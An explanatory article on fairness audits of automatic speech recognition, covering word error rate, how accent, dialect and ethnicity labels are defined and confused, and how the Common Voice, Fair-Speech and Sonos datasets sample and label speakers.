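# Bias and fairness audits of speech recognition: how speakers are sampled and labelled, and what follows for the results

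## What a fairness audit of speech recognition measures

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns speech into text. People use it for dictation, subtitles, automated phone lines, and voice commands to phones and smart speakers. The software learns from recordings and texts which sounds usually go with which words, and which words usually follow one another. It is therefore more likely to mistranscribe people who pronounce or combine words in ways that were rare in that training material.

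A fairness audit of speech recognition checks whether errors fall evenly on different groups of speakers. The auditor needs an audit dataset, a set of recordings with correct transcripts and speaker labels such as accent or ethnicity. The auditor runs the recordings through the software, counts the errors against the correct transcripts, and compares the error rates of the speaker groups. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues did this for Black and white Americans with five companies' systems.

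The errors matter because some people now have to use ASR to reach a service. Some doctors' surgeries in England use an AI receptionist called Emma to answer the phone. In The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*, the patients' watchdog Healthwatch Rotherham reports that Emma responds poorly to regional accents and speech impediments, and one patient describes hanging up without trying to book an appointment. The developer, QuantumLoopAI, replies that more than 90% of patients report an improvement. Both accounts can be true, because only a comparison by group can show who the remaining patients are.

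Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. When a system failed to recognise their speech, 82.8% repeated themselves, and 49.8% reported stopping using the technology. One described putting on "my white voice" for Siri. Mainstream speakers also repeat themselves to machines, but the survey had no comparison group of them, so it cannot show how much heavier the burden is for these communities.

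### Word error rate

Auditors usually measure errors by the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the software's output with the correct transcript and finds the smallest number of changes that separates them. It counts S substituted words, D deleted words and I inserted words, and divides by N, the number of words in the correct transcript:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a speaker says "play the next song please" and the software returns "play next song peas". The output has one deletion ("the") and one substitution ("peas" for "please"), so there are two errors in five words, a word error rate (WER) of 40%. If the software had also inserted "now" at the end, the rate would have been 60%. Insertions can push WER above 100%, because the number of errors is divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*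 (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) found some speakers whose average WER was above 100%.

WER counts every word error equally. Omitting "the" from a request for music does no harm, but it counts as much as a wrong drug name or dose in a dictated medical note. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, lists such medical errors among the ways ASR could injure patients. Two groups with the same WER may therefore suffer quite different harm.

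WER also does not measure unfairness that arises after transcription. A team led from the University of Washington had four speech models score interviews, presentations and language tests. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that the models gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script. *最新研究：頂尖語音 AI 模型評分存偏見 美英口音最高分* (何, 2026) reports that the same models had transcribed all of the speech accurately. An audit by WER would therefore have shown no gap between the accents.

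### Accent, dialect and the other labels

Linguists commonly distinguish an accent, which is a way of pronouncing a language, from a dialect, which also has its own grammar and vocabulary, as Markl and Lai explain in *Everyone has an accent* (2023). In this sense everyone has an accent, and "no accent" is what people call the standard one. African American English is a family of dialects that many, but not all, Black Americans speak. Its grammar includes the habitual "be", so "she be working" means that she works regularly. Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues stress in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* that African American English follows its own rules and varies with region, age and gender.

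A person's first language (L1) is the one they learned first, and an L2 speaker of English learned another language before English. Nationality is citizenship of a state. Race is a social grouping based on ancestry and appearance, while ethnicity is based on shared descent and culture. Datasets often merge race and ethnicity into one field. For example, Fair-Speech, a collection of voice commands from paid speakers in the United States, lists Black, white, Asian and Hispanic speakers under "ethnicity".

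These attributes often occur together, so it is easy to mistake one for another. Tunde, an invented speaker, grew up in Glasgow with parents from Lagos and spoke only Yoruba until nursery school. He pronounces English as his classmates did, and at work he uses the grammar and vocabulary of standard English. Markl and Lai describe this combination of a local accent and the standard dialect as frequent.

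| Attribute | Tunde | How it can affect the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Accent | Glaswegian | Directly, through the sound signal |
| Dialect | Standard English (at work) | Through the words and grammar chosen, and often through the sound |
| First language | Yoruba | Through the accent and word choice it may leave in a later language |
| Ethnicity | Yoruba | Only through something else, such as accent, dialect or the names he mentions |
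| Race | Black | Only through something else, such as where and among whom he grew up |
| Nationality | British | Only through something else, such as the accents he heard as a child |

Tunde is British and has a Glaswegian accent, but English is not his first language. An auditor who groups speakers by first language puts him with people who learned English at thirty, and one who groups them by nationality puts him with a newsreader from Surrey. Only grouping by accent puts him with people who sound like him. If the software misrecognises Glaswegian vowels, the auditor needs that grouping to make sense of its errors on his speech.

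Research practice is looser than these definitions. *Accented Speech Recognition* (2021), a survey of the field, treats "accent" and "dialect" as interchangeable. Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024), in *Speaking of accent*, read 22 papers on ASR that mentioned accent or dialect and found that none defined either term. Ten papers grouped speakers by region or nationality, eight by whether they were native speakers, four by first language and two by race, and some papers used more than one of these groupings. Results from such papers are hard to compare even when they all use the word "accent".

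The source of a label also matters. Speakers may choose or write their own labels, which are called self-reports, or a listener, researcher or program may assign them. When a dataset lacks the label an auditor wants, the auditor may use a proxy, which is another recorded attribute that stands in for the missing one, such as postcode for ethnicity or nationality for accent. A proxy is less useful the more weakly it is related to the missing attribute. Nationality is a poor proxy for accent, for example, because British speakers can have very different accents.

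### From a population to a statement about people

The claim that a speech recognition system serves Scottish speakers worse than English ones depends on the population studied, the sample drawn from it, the label given to each speaker, the transcript of each recording and the average for each group. An error in any of these, or in the wording of the claim itself, can suggest a gap that doesn't exist or hide a real one.

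The population is everyone the audit's claim covers, but the recordings may come from a narrower group. Fair-Speech, for example, contains no children or old people, as Herron and colleagues point out. A small gap between groups in that dataset would therefore be weak evidence about a smart speaker in a family kitchen.

The groups in a sample can differ by chance in ways that distort an audit's results. Herron and colleagues imagine a dataset in which 1 man in 20 has Parkinson's disease, which makes speech harder to recognise, but only 1 woman in 100. If WER were, for example, 10% for everyone without the disease and 50% for everyone with it, the men would average 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 50 = 12% and the women 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 50 = 10.4%. The audit would show a higher WER for men, although the software is equally accurate for healthy men and healthy women. Parkinson's is a confounder here, a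 factor that differs between the groups and also affects errors, so its effect can be mistaken for a group effect. An auditor can correct for it if the dataset records it, but often the dataset does not.

With labels, the danger is that the same word means different things to different speakers. Lin and colleagues state the requirement formally. Let C be the trait the auditor has in mind, L the label that stands for it and G the group. Then for any two groups g and g′,

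P(L | C, G = g) = P(L | C, G = g′)

People who share a trait must be equally likely to get its label, whichever group they belong to. The label "native speaker" can easily break this rule because, as Markl and Lai note, speakers differ over who counts as one. Suppose one person grew up speaking English in Leeds, and another grew up speaking both English and Yoruba in Lagos. If speakers like the first tick "native" and speakers like the second do not, the "non-native" group includes lifelong speakers of English, and its WER no longer describes only learners.

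People write the transcripts that an audit treats as correct, and Prinos and colleagues observe that transcribers, like all listeners, best understand the accents they know. Suppose a speaker says "she be working" and the transcriber writes "she is working". Software that returns the speaker's exact words is then marked wrong on one word in three, an error rate of 33%. Software that converts the dialect to standard grammar has an error rate of 0%, so an auditor could rank the worse system first.

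A group's average depends on how much each speaker recorded. If one person recorded half of the group's sentences and the auditor pools them all, that person's speech has half the weight in the average.

A gap between two averages shows only how one program performed on one set of recordings. An auditor may go on to conclude that Scottish speakers get worse service in daily life, or that their pronunciation causes the software's errors. These are separate claims, and a single gap seldom supports both.

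### Worse service, or harder pronunciation?

A fairness audit can test whether a group gets worse results when its members use the software for their own purposes, or whether their pronunciation causes errors when all else is equal. The answers can differ. Suppose two groups both get a word error rate (WER) of 6% when they read identical sentences aloud. In everyday use, one group has a WER of 14% and the other 8%, because members of the first group often ask for singers and relatives whose names were rare in the training data. The first group gets worse service, but on this evidence their pronunciation is not the cause. Better coverage of those names in the training data would probably help them, while more recordings of their accent might make little difference.

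To answer the service question, the auditor needs recordings of people speaking as they normally do, in their own words, on their own phones and in their own homes. Herron and colleagues warn that a dataset in which everyone speaks comparable texts cannot accurately estimate real-world bias if the groups normally choose different words. Similarly, if poorer speakers more often have old microphones and noisy rooms, cleaning up the recordings removes part of what the auditor set out to measure. Local conditions also matter. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* lists trouble with local accents among patients' most common concerns about AI receptionists, and finds that results depended heavily on how each surgery had set up the system.

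A company that audits recordings of customers using its software could still find a smaller gap between groups than it would if they spoke naturally. Many of the people Liang and Wassink surveyed slowed down, changed their words or gave up when the software failed. Those who give up leave no further recordings, and those who continue may speak differently to software than they do to people.

To answer the pronunciation question, an audit needs nearly the opposite data: the same words from everyone, recorded on similar equipment, from speakers who are otherwise similar. A study by Lai, van Hell and Lipski, summarised in the Linguistic Society of America's *Meet the Authors* (2026), comes close. The researchers compared read speech from Eastern Tennessee and Central Pennsylvania and found that one ASR system recognised the Tennessee speakers' vowels less accurately. They traced half of the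 Tennessee errors to the Southern Vowel Shift, a regional change in how people pronounce vowels. Because the researchers tied particular errors to particular sounds, their result is better evidence about pronunciation than a difference in WER alone would be. It does not show how often the same people fail to get through on the telephone.

People who read matched sentences aloud tend to speak more tensely and formally than they otherwise would, according to *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023), so their recorded accent may differ slightly from their everyday one. The speakers also still differ from one another in other ways. Herron and colleagues see synthetic voices that differ in only one trait as a possible solution. Lin and colleagues are more doubtful. They say that no current method changes a demographic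 trait in a voice without changing anything else, and that voice conversion leaves traces in the signal that may themselves cause errors. Until someone can rule out those traces as the cause, an error on a converted voice is weak evidence of a problem with the accent, and carefully matched human speakers seem to be the safer test.

Descriptions of the Fair-Speech dataset show how easily the two questions are confused. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), a comparison of ASR models, states that the dataset's speakers all read the same prompted sentences, and concludes that any difference in WER must come from the acoustics or the model. Herron and colleagues report that the same people spoke their commands rather than reading them. If the speakers chose their own wording, part of any gap may come from the words. Even if they all said the same sentences, "acoustics" would include the microphone,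 the room and the individual voice as well as the accent.

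## How Common Voice collects its speakers and recordings

Common Voice is a collection of voice recordings run by Mozilla. Volunteers began recording English for it in 2017, and anyone can download it for free. The recordings come with transcripts and, for some speakers, accent, age and gender labels, so auditors can compare groups without recording anyone themselves.

### From a sentence on a screen to a test set

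In the procedure described in *Common Voice* (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, 2019), a website or app shows a volunteer a sentence to read aloud, and that sentence becomes the transcript. Other volunteers listen to the recording, or clip, while viewing the sentence and vote on whether the two match. A clip is marked valid after two votes in favour or invalid after two against, so a third listener decides if the first two disagree. Clips still undecided when Mozilla publishes a release go into a portion named "other".

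Three further portions contain only valid clips. Developers train software on the train portion, compare versions and settings on the dev portion, and measure the finished software's errors on the test portion. Each speaker appears in only one of the three, because software could otherwise do well on a test speaker just by having learned that person's voice. Each sentence also appears only once across the three.

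Mozilla Common Voice's English datasheet, *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (March 2026), lists 2,574,404 clips from 99,724 speakers, totalling 3,766 hours.

| Portion | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1,881,067 | 73.1% of all clips |
| Invalid | 310,527 | 12.1% of all clips |
| Other | 382,810 | 14.9% of all clips |
| Train | 1,147,812 | 61.0% of valid clips |
| Dev | 16,403 | 0.9% of valid clips |
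| Test | 16,403 | 0.9% of valid clips |

About 700,000 valid clips are in none of the last three portions. Mozilla published version 26.0 in June 2026, but the announcement, Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live*, gives only combined totals for all languages. The English figures have probably changed little, because version 25.0 has only about 1% more English clips and speakers than Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, from half a year earlier.

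The size of the test portion comes from a statistical calculation. Ardila and colleagues wanted enough clips for 99% confidence and a margin of error of one percentage point, relative to the N clips in the train portion. The standard formula for this is

n₀ = 2.58² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 16,641

n = n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1) / N)

With N = 1,147,812 this gives n = 16,403, exactly the number in the datasheet. The calculation is for a single proportion over all clips, such as the share that contain an error, and does not account for accents. Welsh English makes up 0.12% of the English clips, so the test portion would hold about 19 Welsh clips, for which the margin of error is about 30 percentage points. An auditor studying the smaller accents therefore also has to use valid clips from outside the test portion, where a few people can account for a large share of the recordings.

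### Clips per speaker

Dividing clips by speakers in the datasheet's accent table gives very different results for different accents.

| Accent label | Speakers | Clips | Clips per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10,918 | 572,552 | 52 |
| England | 3,419 | 203,338 | 59 |
| India and South Asia | 3,011 | 152,535 | 51 |
| Southern Africa | 429 | 60,057 | 140 |
| Scotland | 267 | 68,091 | 255 |
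| Ireland | 266 | 11,204 | 42 |
| Wales | 119 | 3,032 | 25 |

The Scottish group has only one more speaker than the Irish group but six times as many clips, so an auditor who counted clips would wrongly think it was much better covered.

These averages also don't show how unevenly people contribute within a group. Suppose that 5 of the 267 Scottish speakers recorded half of the Scottish clips, that all clips are equally long, and that the software has a WER of 15% for each of the other 262 speakers. If its WER is 5% for each of the five, the WER over all Scottish clips is 10%. If it is 25% for each of them, the overall WER is 20%. The five speakers alone would make Scottish English look better served than another accent with a WER of 15% in the first case and worse served in the second. If the auditor instead calculates a WER for each speaker and averages those, the results are 14.8% and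 15.2%.

The English datasheet does not show how many clips the most active Scottish speakers recorded. For Pashto, a language of Afghanistan and Pakistan, Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash (2026), in *From Scarcity to Scale*, measured the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes:

G = 1 − 2 ∫₀¹ L(p) dp

Here L(p) is the share of valid clips that came from the least active fraction p of speakers. G is 0 if everyone recorded the same amount and approaches 1 if one person recorded nearly everything. For the 6,654 Pashto speakers in version 24.0, G was 0.941, the same value as if about 390 of them had recorded all the clips in equal shares and the rest had recorded none. Small languages can depend on even fewer people. Mozilla Common Voice lists 11,264 Cornish clips from 10 speakers, so a comparison of Cornish men and women would have, at best, about five people in each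 group.

The official test portion may be less exposed to this problem than the full collection. In Ardila and colleagues' early split of the German recordings, 1,029 people supplied the 7,897 test clips, about 8 each, while 318 people supplied the 65,745 training clips, about 207 each. If the current English portions follow the same pattern, an auditor has to choose between a test portion with many speakers but few clips for the less common accents, and a larger set of valid clips in which heavy contributors have more influence on the results. An auditor who uses the larger set can reduce that influence by capping the number of clips per speaker.

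### Who volunteers and who fills in a profile

Common Voice accepts recordings from anyone who volunteers. Markl and McNulty (2022), in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, say that who volunteers depends on free time, technical skills, access to digital technology and the culture of the project. News coverage can matter even more. Rahman and ur Rehman (2026), in *Pashto Common Voice*, report that the number of Pashto speakers rose from 9 to 971 between the March and June 2024 releases. The website had not changed in that time, but the broadcaster Voice of America had run Pashto-language reports about the project. Rahman and ur Rehman think that most contributors live abroad and that northern varieties of Pashto are probably over-represented as a result.

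Such waves of recruits can make two releases hard to compare. The Pashto collection grew from 107,781 clips in September 2025 to 2,407,799 in December, so more than 95% of the later release was new. If an auditor tested the same software on both releases and found that a gap between groups had closed, the new volunteers would be a likely explanation. Jahani and colleagues found that people in their twenties and thirties had recorded 79% of the Pashto clips in the December release, and people aged sixty or over had recorded less than 0.1%.

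A second selection happens when volunteers decide whether to fill in a profile. Mozilla Common Voice asks for age, sex and accent to find out which groups are missing, but answering is optional. In English, 21.9% of speakers declared a gender, yet 61.1% of clips have a gender label, because those speakers average about 70 clips each, compared with 13 for speakers who gave no gender. The datasheet's gender rows add up to 102,008 speakers, about 2,300 more than the dataset contains, presumably because some people filled in their profile after they began recording and so appear in two rows.

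Rahman and ur Rehman report that 98% of Pashto speakers had given no gender in version 23.0, while Jahani and colleagues report that 42% of Pashto clips had no gender recorded in version 24.0. Because the first figure is a share of speakers and the second a share of clips, the difference between them does not show that volunteers became more willing to state their gender.

Accent labels are similarly incomplete. The English accent table covers 58% of clips but at most 23% of speakers, so an audit of accents leaves out more than three-quarters of the volunteers. The labelled speakers also recorded more clips each, on average, than the rest. If regular contributors read more fluently or have better microphones, the labelled speakers will have a lower WER than the others. This would have little effect on a comparison between accents if it applied equally to all of them, but an auditor cannot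 check that because the other speakers' accents are unknown.

Speakers without a specific accent label may differ from those with one. Meyer, Rauchenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Artie Bias Corpus*, listened to almost two thousand English clips and had the impression that a large share of the speakers had non-native accents. The accent menu at the time had no option for these speakers, and Meyer and colleagues suspected that many had chosen "other" or left the field blank. If so, an audit of the labelled accents would miss many non-native speakers, who may have the most trouble being understood.

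### Do listeners reject unfamiliar accents?

Listeners could also distort an audit by voting down clips in accents they do not know. Suppose a fifth of the clips for one accent have a WER of 40% and the rest have a WER of 10%, for an average of 16%. If listeners reject half of the difficult clips because they cannot follow them, the average for the remaining clips is 13.3%, and the audit would underestimate the errors for that accent.

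Nobody seems to have published rejection rates by accent, which would help show whether this happens. In version 25.0, listeners rejected 14% of the English clips they reached a decision on, but the datasheet does not break that figure down by accent. Mozilla's published files contain each clip's votes and accent label, so a researcher could calculate the rates. A higher rate for one accent would still be ambiguous, because its speakers might have misread more sentences or used worse microphones. People who know the accent would have to listen to the rejected clips again to find out why they were rejected.

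Volunteers' accounts suggest that reviewers can be either lenient or strict towards unfamiliar accents. In a Mozilla forum thread, *Reviewing recordings that are hard to understand, but likely correct?*, one volunteer describes covering the sentence and trying to write down what the speaker said. The accents they found difficult were usually Indian. In one clip they heard "kindly signed in" where the text was "currently signed to", but they found nothing wrong with the pronunciation when they could see the text. Seeing the sentence probably makes listeners more lenient towards unfamiliar accents. But when the volunteer asked what to do with this clip, a member of the Common Voice team at first advised rejecting it because they thought the speaker had added words.

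In another thread, *Discussion of new guidelines for recording validation*, a volunteer reports rejecting pronunciations that are "extreme" or too close to a different word, and skipping a clip when unsure. Skipping could matter as much as rejecting, because a clip that listeners keep skipping stays in "other" and never reaches the test portion. In the same discussion, a team member tells a contributor that listeners might wrongly reject their clips because the voting criteria do not mention speech pathologies.

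The Artie Bias Corpus was an early attempt to turn part of Common Voice into an audit dataset. Meyer and colleagues took the 1,903 clips in the June 2019 English test set that had at least one profile label and listened to them again. The listeners were all native speakers of American English, and a clip stayed in only if two out of three approved it. They also removed 22 clips of children, one of singing and one with a problematic text. After both steps, 1,712 clips remained, about 2.4 hours of speech.

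Meyer and colleagues removed 9.4% of the clips labelled as United States English, 13.3% of those labelled as England English and 6.1% of those labelled as Indian. This is evidence against the idea that American listeners were hard on Indian accents, but it is weak. Only 17 Indian clips were removed, and rates based on such small numbers evidently vary a good deal by chance. The rate for Canadian clips was 24% (13 of 55), although Americans should have had little trouble with that accent. Volunteers had also already approved every clip, so any Indian speech that the first listeners turned down was gone before Meyer and colleagues began.

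Their work does establish that volunteers' approval doesn't guarantee a correct transcript. They rejected 167 clips, about 9%, that two volunteers had accepted. When volunteers accept a misread sentence, an audit counts a faithful transcription of it as an error. The second check was itself uncertain, since agreement between pairs of listeners ranged from 0.28 to 0.51 on the kappa statistic, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

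Mozilla's own DeepSpeech software got nearly twice as many characters wrong in clips labelled with an Indian accent as in those labelled with a United States accent, a gap large enough to detect in this corpus. The corpus was too small for most other comparisons. Men had recorded 84% of the clips, a third of all clips had no accent label, and only the United States, Indian and England accent groups had 50 clips or more. There were 12 Scottish clips and 3 Welsh ones.

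Some researchers use the votes to narrow their sample further. For each of three accents, *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) takes the 50 clips with the best combination of many up-votes and few down-votes. This is a sensible way to get clear recordings, but it favours speakers whom the voters found easy to understand. It may also favour old recordings, because normally no more than three people vote on a clip, but Ardila and colleagues mention faults in the early voting system that let some clips collect more votes.

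### Read sentences, and no field for ethnicity

Nearly 93% of the English sentences come from Wikipedia. One example in the datasheet is "Pus collects in the renal pelvis and causes distension of the kidney," and few people talk to their phones in sentences like this. Because the volunteers read aloud, they also do not choose their own grammar. Someone who often uses the habitual "be" of African American English will use it in a recording only if the displayed sentence contains it. An audit on Common Voice can therefore detect problems with pronunciation but will largely miss problems with dialect grammar.

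Having people with different accents read the same sentences would help to isolate pronunciation. This never happens within the train, dev and test portions, because each sentence appears there only once. Some sentences are repeated among the other valid clips, but English has 2.6 million clips for 1.7 million sentences, an average of about 1.5 clips per sentence. Differences in wording should mostly average out over thousands of clips per accent, but with only 19 clips, one group could easily get more of the medical vocabulary than another.

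Common Voice data can't support conclusions about ethnicity. Markl and McNulty pointed out in 2022 that it did not ask for race or ethnicity and that its accent menu did not include African American English. Version 25.0 still has fields for age, gender, accent and language variant but none for race or ethnicity. A good result for United States English could therefore hide a serious gap. If one speaker in ten had a WER of 19% and the rest had 9%, the average would be 10%, and an auditor would have no label to identify the speakers with the higher rate.

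An auditor cannot use Common Voice to estimate what share of Scottish people have trouble with a system, or how large the average gap is between Scottish and English users. Those estimates require a sample in which the auditor knows how likely each kind of person was to be included. Recruiting more volunteers from the same circles would not solve this. Common Voice is better suited to comparing two systems on the same clips, because the speakers and sentences are then the same for both. If one system has a much smaller gap between accents than the other, the selection of speakers cannot fully explain the difference, although the result might change with other speakers.

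### Spontaneous Speech

Mozilla has since started a separate collection, Common Voice Spontaneous Speech, in which volunteers answer questions such as "Do you exercise often?" in their own words and other volunteers transcribe the answers. These recordings are closer to everyday use and allow for a speaker's own grammar, but there are still very few in English. *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 3.0* (Mozilla Common Voice, 2026) lists 6,382 English clips from 596 speakers, about 18 hours in total. Volunteers had not transcribed 69% of the clips, and the test portion contained 573 clips.

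Shortly after the release, a user checked the files and posted the results on Mozilla's forum as *SpS. Questions and Problems in English Dataset*. Many of the "English" answers were in other languages, mainly Japanese, and several of these were in the test portion. One speaker with the accent label "United States English" had answered at length in Pashto. An audit that used this clip would include its errors in the error rate for American speakers. The Common Voice team explained that the site set English as the default language, so recordings from people who did not change the setting went into the English dataset.

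The speaker counts are unreliable too. In the same thread, the team confirmed that volunteers had received a new identifier on each visit. There may therefore be considerably fewer than 596 speakers, and one person's voice could be in both the train and the test portion. An auditor also cannot tell whether a few people made most of a group's recordings, and cannot correct for this by averaging errors by speaker. The team decided to withdraw the English dataset until it had fixed the file. Mozilla's announcement of version 4.0 in June 2026 does not mention English.

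## How Fair-Speech and other paid audit datasets are built

An auditor who pays speakers can choose whom to record and ask everyone for the same personal details. Meta did this for Fair-Speech, a dataset it released in 2023 for testing speech recognition. For this dataset, 593 people in the United States recorded about 26,500 voice commands on their phones (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*). According to Meta's *Fair-speech dataset for assistant domains*, every recording is labelled with the speaker's self-reported gender, age, ethnicity, socio-economic background, education level and first language. In Common Voice, such details are optional and don't include ethnicity.

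### Commands in the speakers' own words

The commands cover seven domains: music, photo and video capture, utilities, notification control, messaging, calling and dictation. For each domain, speakers responded in their own words to a broad prompt, such as how they would search for a song, or how they would make plans with friends and decide where to meet. The recordings last about seven seconds on average.

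Veliche and colleagues preferred this to reading because people pause in different places when they read aloud and may mispronounce names they do not know. If a reader mispronounces a singer's name and the software transcribes it wrongly, the audit counts an error, although a fan asking for that singer would have said the name correctly.

The cost is that two groups may say different things. Suppose software gets 40% of names wrong but only 4% of other words. If names make up 5% of one group's words and 15% of another's, the WERs are

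0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 4 = 5.8%

0.15 × 40 + 0.85 × 4 = 9.4%

The gap is 3.6 percentage points even if both groups pronounce everything alike.

Herron and colleagues looked for such differences by calculating what share of each speaker's words was missing from an English dictionary. The share varied little between groups, especially the larger ones, and the groups with the most errors were not always those with the most unusual words. Names and slang are therefore unlikely to explain the largest gaps. But this crude check misses song titles made of ordinary words, such as "Yesterday", and differences in grammar. Auditors using Fair-Speech cannot assume, as *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* does, that everyone used the same wording.

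### Whom Meta recorded

Fair-Speech has far more speakers from small ethnic groups than a random sample of Americans would. The population shares below are rounded from the 2020 census and cover people who reported a single race and were not Hispanic. The census counts Middle Eastern and North African people as white, but about 1% of the population wrote in such an origin.

| Ethnicity | Speakers | Share of speakers | Share of US population | Recordings per speaker |
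|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 180 | 30.4% | 12% | 43 |
| White | 124 | 20.9% | 58% | 46 |
| Native American | 105 | 17.7% | 0.7% | 44 |
| Asian | 82 | 13.8% | 6% | 47 |
| Hispanic | 63 | 10.6% | 19% | 45 |
| Pacific Islander | 22 | 3.7% | 0.2% | 44 |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 17 | 2.9% | 1% | 44 |

A random sample of 593 Americans would contain about four Native Americans and one Pacific Islander, too few to say anything about either group. Recording more people from a small group than its population share is called oversampling. Its benefit depends on the group. If speakers' individual WERs have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages of two groups with n₁ and n₂ speakers has a standard error of

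σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Herron and colleagues consider 15 percentage points a reasonable value of σ for Fair-Speech. The standard error for a comparison of Native American and white speakers is then 7.5 points in the random sample and 2.0 points in Fair-Speech. For Black and white speakers, the standard error falls only from 2.0 to 1.8 points, because a random sample would already contain about 70 Black speakers.

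Some groups are still small. Herron and colleagues calculate that an auditor needs about 35 speakers per group to reliably detect a difference of ten points, and the Pacific Islander and Middle Eastern groups have fewer. Detecting a difference of five points takes about 140 per group. Only the comparison of Black and white speakers meets that threshold, and narrowly, since groups of 180 and 124 give the same precision as two groups of 147.

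Because of the oversampling, the average over all of Fair-Speech describes no real population. Suppose a system has a WER of 12% for Black speakers and 6% for everyone else. Its average over the speakers in the dataset is 7.8%, but with the census share of Black Americans it would be 6.7%. An auditor who wants a national figure can weight each group's WER by that group's population share p:

WER = Σ p_g × WER_g

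This corrects only the ethnic mix. The 17 Middle Eastern speakers still represent all Middle Eastern Americans, whatever their age, income or home state. Veliche and colleagues point out that men made many more of the Black group's recordings than women did, while women made more of the Asian group's. Comparing all men with all women therefore partly compares Black speakers with Asian speakers.

Unlike the accent groups in Common Voice, the ethnic groups in Fair-Speech all average about the same number of recordings per speaker, so each group's share of the recordings roughly matches its share of the speakers.

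### Missing speakers and misleading labels

The speakers in Fair-Speech are aged 18 to 65. Veliche and colleagues left out people aged 66 or over and non-binary people because there were too few of each. Dropping a tiny group avoids publishing an unreliable average, but it also means nobody can later combine these recordings with others to form a larger group.

Meta also excluded people in Illinois, Washington and Texas, without giving a reason. All three states restrict companies' use of biometric data such as voiceprints, which may be why. An audit on Fair-Speech therefore includes nobody living in Chicago, Houston or Seattle. This especially weakens conclusions about African American English, which varies by region.

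The dataset shrank slightly after its release. Meta's *Improving fairness and robustness in speech recognition* (2023) announced 595 speakers and about 27,055 recordings, but the later count is 593 speakers and 26,471 recordings. Two speakers with an average number of recordings would account for only about 90 of the 584 missing recordings, so Meta probably removed some by other speakers too. These removals could explain small differences between early and late audits.

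Veliche and colleagues label Fair-Speech speakers by "geographic variation", but the label's three values are income bands: 335 speakers earn up to $50,000 a year, 217 earn between $50,000 and $100,000, and 41 earn more. (Their text gives 50 speakers for the top band, but the total of 593 requires 41.) Fair-Speech therefore cannot be used to compare regions, and anyone who took the label's name literally would report a gap between income groups as a gap between regions.

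Fair-Speech cannot be used to compare accents directly. Meta lists accents among the dataset's intended uses and says participants supplied their accent, but neither the published counts nor *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models* (2026), which used the dataset, lists an accent label. The closest label is first language. This is English for 482 speakers, and the other 111 are spread over so many languages that each has about four speakers on average. Only Spanish and Mandarin have many more recordings than the rest.

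Ethnicity would be a poor substitute for an accent label. In its 2023 announcement, Meta also described experiments on a separate dataset of 867 speakers, some of whom had named their own accent, and concluded that self-identified ethnicity and geographic labels were poor indicators of accent. An audit on Fair-Speech can therefore show that software makes more errors for Black speakers, but not which of them speak African American English or whether those who do account for the higher average error rate.

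### How Meta transcribed the commands

When speakers choose their own words, the recordings have to be transcribed. Veliche and colleagues asked transcribers to keep colloquial and repeated words as spoken. External contractors transcribed the recordings in several passes until three versions agreed. For the tenth of recordings where three versions never agreed, Meta's own linguistic engineers decided on the transcript.

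The team then compared the transcripts with the output of several speech recognition models. In the 650 cases where confidence was low, it sent the recordings to contractors who knew the relevant culture. Finally, a linguist checked 200 randomly chosen transcripts and found a WER of 1.47%.

This procedure is much more careful than two volunteers' votes and should remove most slips, but it is weaker against misunderstandings that several people share. According to Meta, all the transcribers were based outside the United States. If three of them are unfamiliar with the habitual "be" and all miss it, they agree on the wrong transcript. The comparison with software would reveal the mistake only if the software transcribed the sentence correctly.

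An error rate of 1.47% in the transcripts matters more as speech recognition software improves. The most accurate model in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* has a word error rate of 4.7% on Fair-Speech, so faulty transcripts could account for up to a third of its apparent errors.

The check also provides little evidence about whether transcript accuracy differs between groups. A random sample of 200 recordings would include about 59 by Black speakers, 43 by white speakers and 6 by Middle Eastern speakers. If transcripts were wrong on 3% of words for one group and 1% for another, software that made no mistakes would appear to have an error rate two percentage points higher for the first group. An auditor could measure such differences by having people who know each variety of English check the transcripts of a few hundred recordings from each group.

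Meta instructed annotators to transcribe only speech that was clear and unambiguous, and to flag the rest as unintelligible. This may hide some errors and, as with rejected clips in Common Voice, would lower the measured WER of any group the annotators found harder to follow. Meta's page does not give the number of flagged recordings for any group.

### The Sonos dataset

Sonos, a maker of wireless speakers, paid people to record requests for a voice assistant that plays music. In total, 1,038 people made about 170,000 recordings, an average of 164 each. Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues (2024) published the recordings and the code for their analysis in *Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset*. Typical requests are "volume off" and "turn the volume of the radio down a few levels". Unlike Fair-Speech, the dataset includes children, and its youngest age group is 9 to 16.

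Its main label, "dialectal region", combines native speakers' US region with non-native speakers' origin. According to *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Saha, Bao and Patwari, 2026), six of its eight values are regions of the United States and apply to native speakers of any ethnicity. The other two, "Asian" and "Latino", are for non-native speakers from Asia and Latin America, wherever in the country they live. A native speaker who grew up in Los Angeles with Korean parents is therefore labelled "Western", while a non-native speaker who moved there from Seoul is labelled "Asian".

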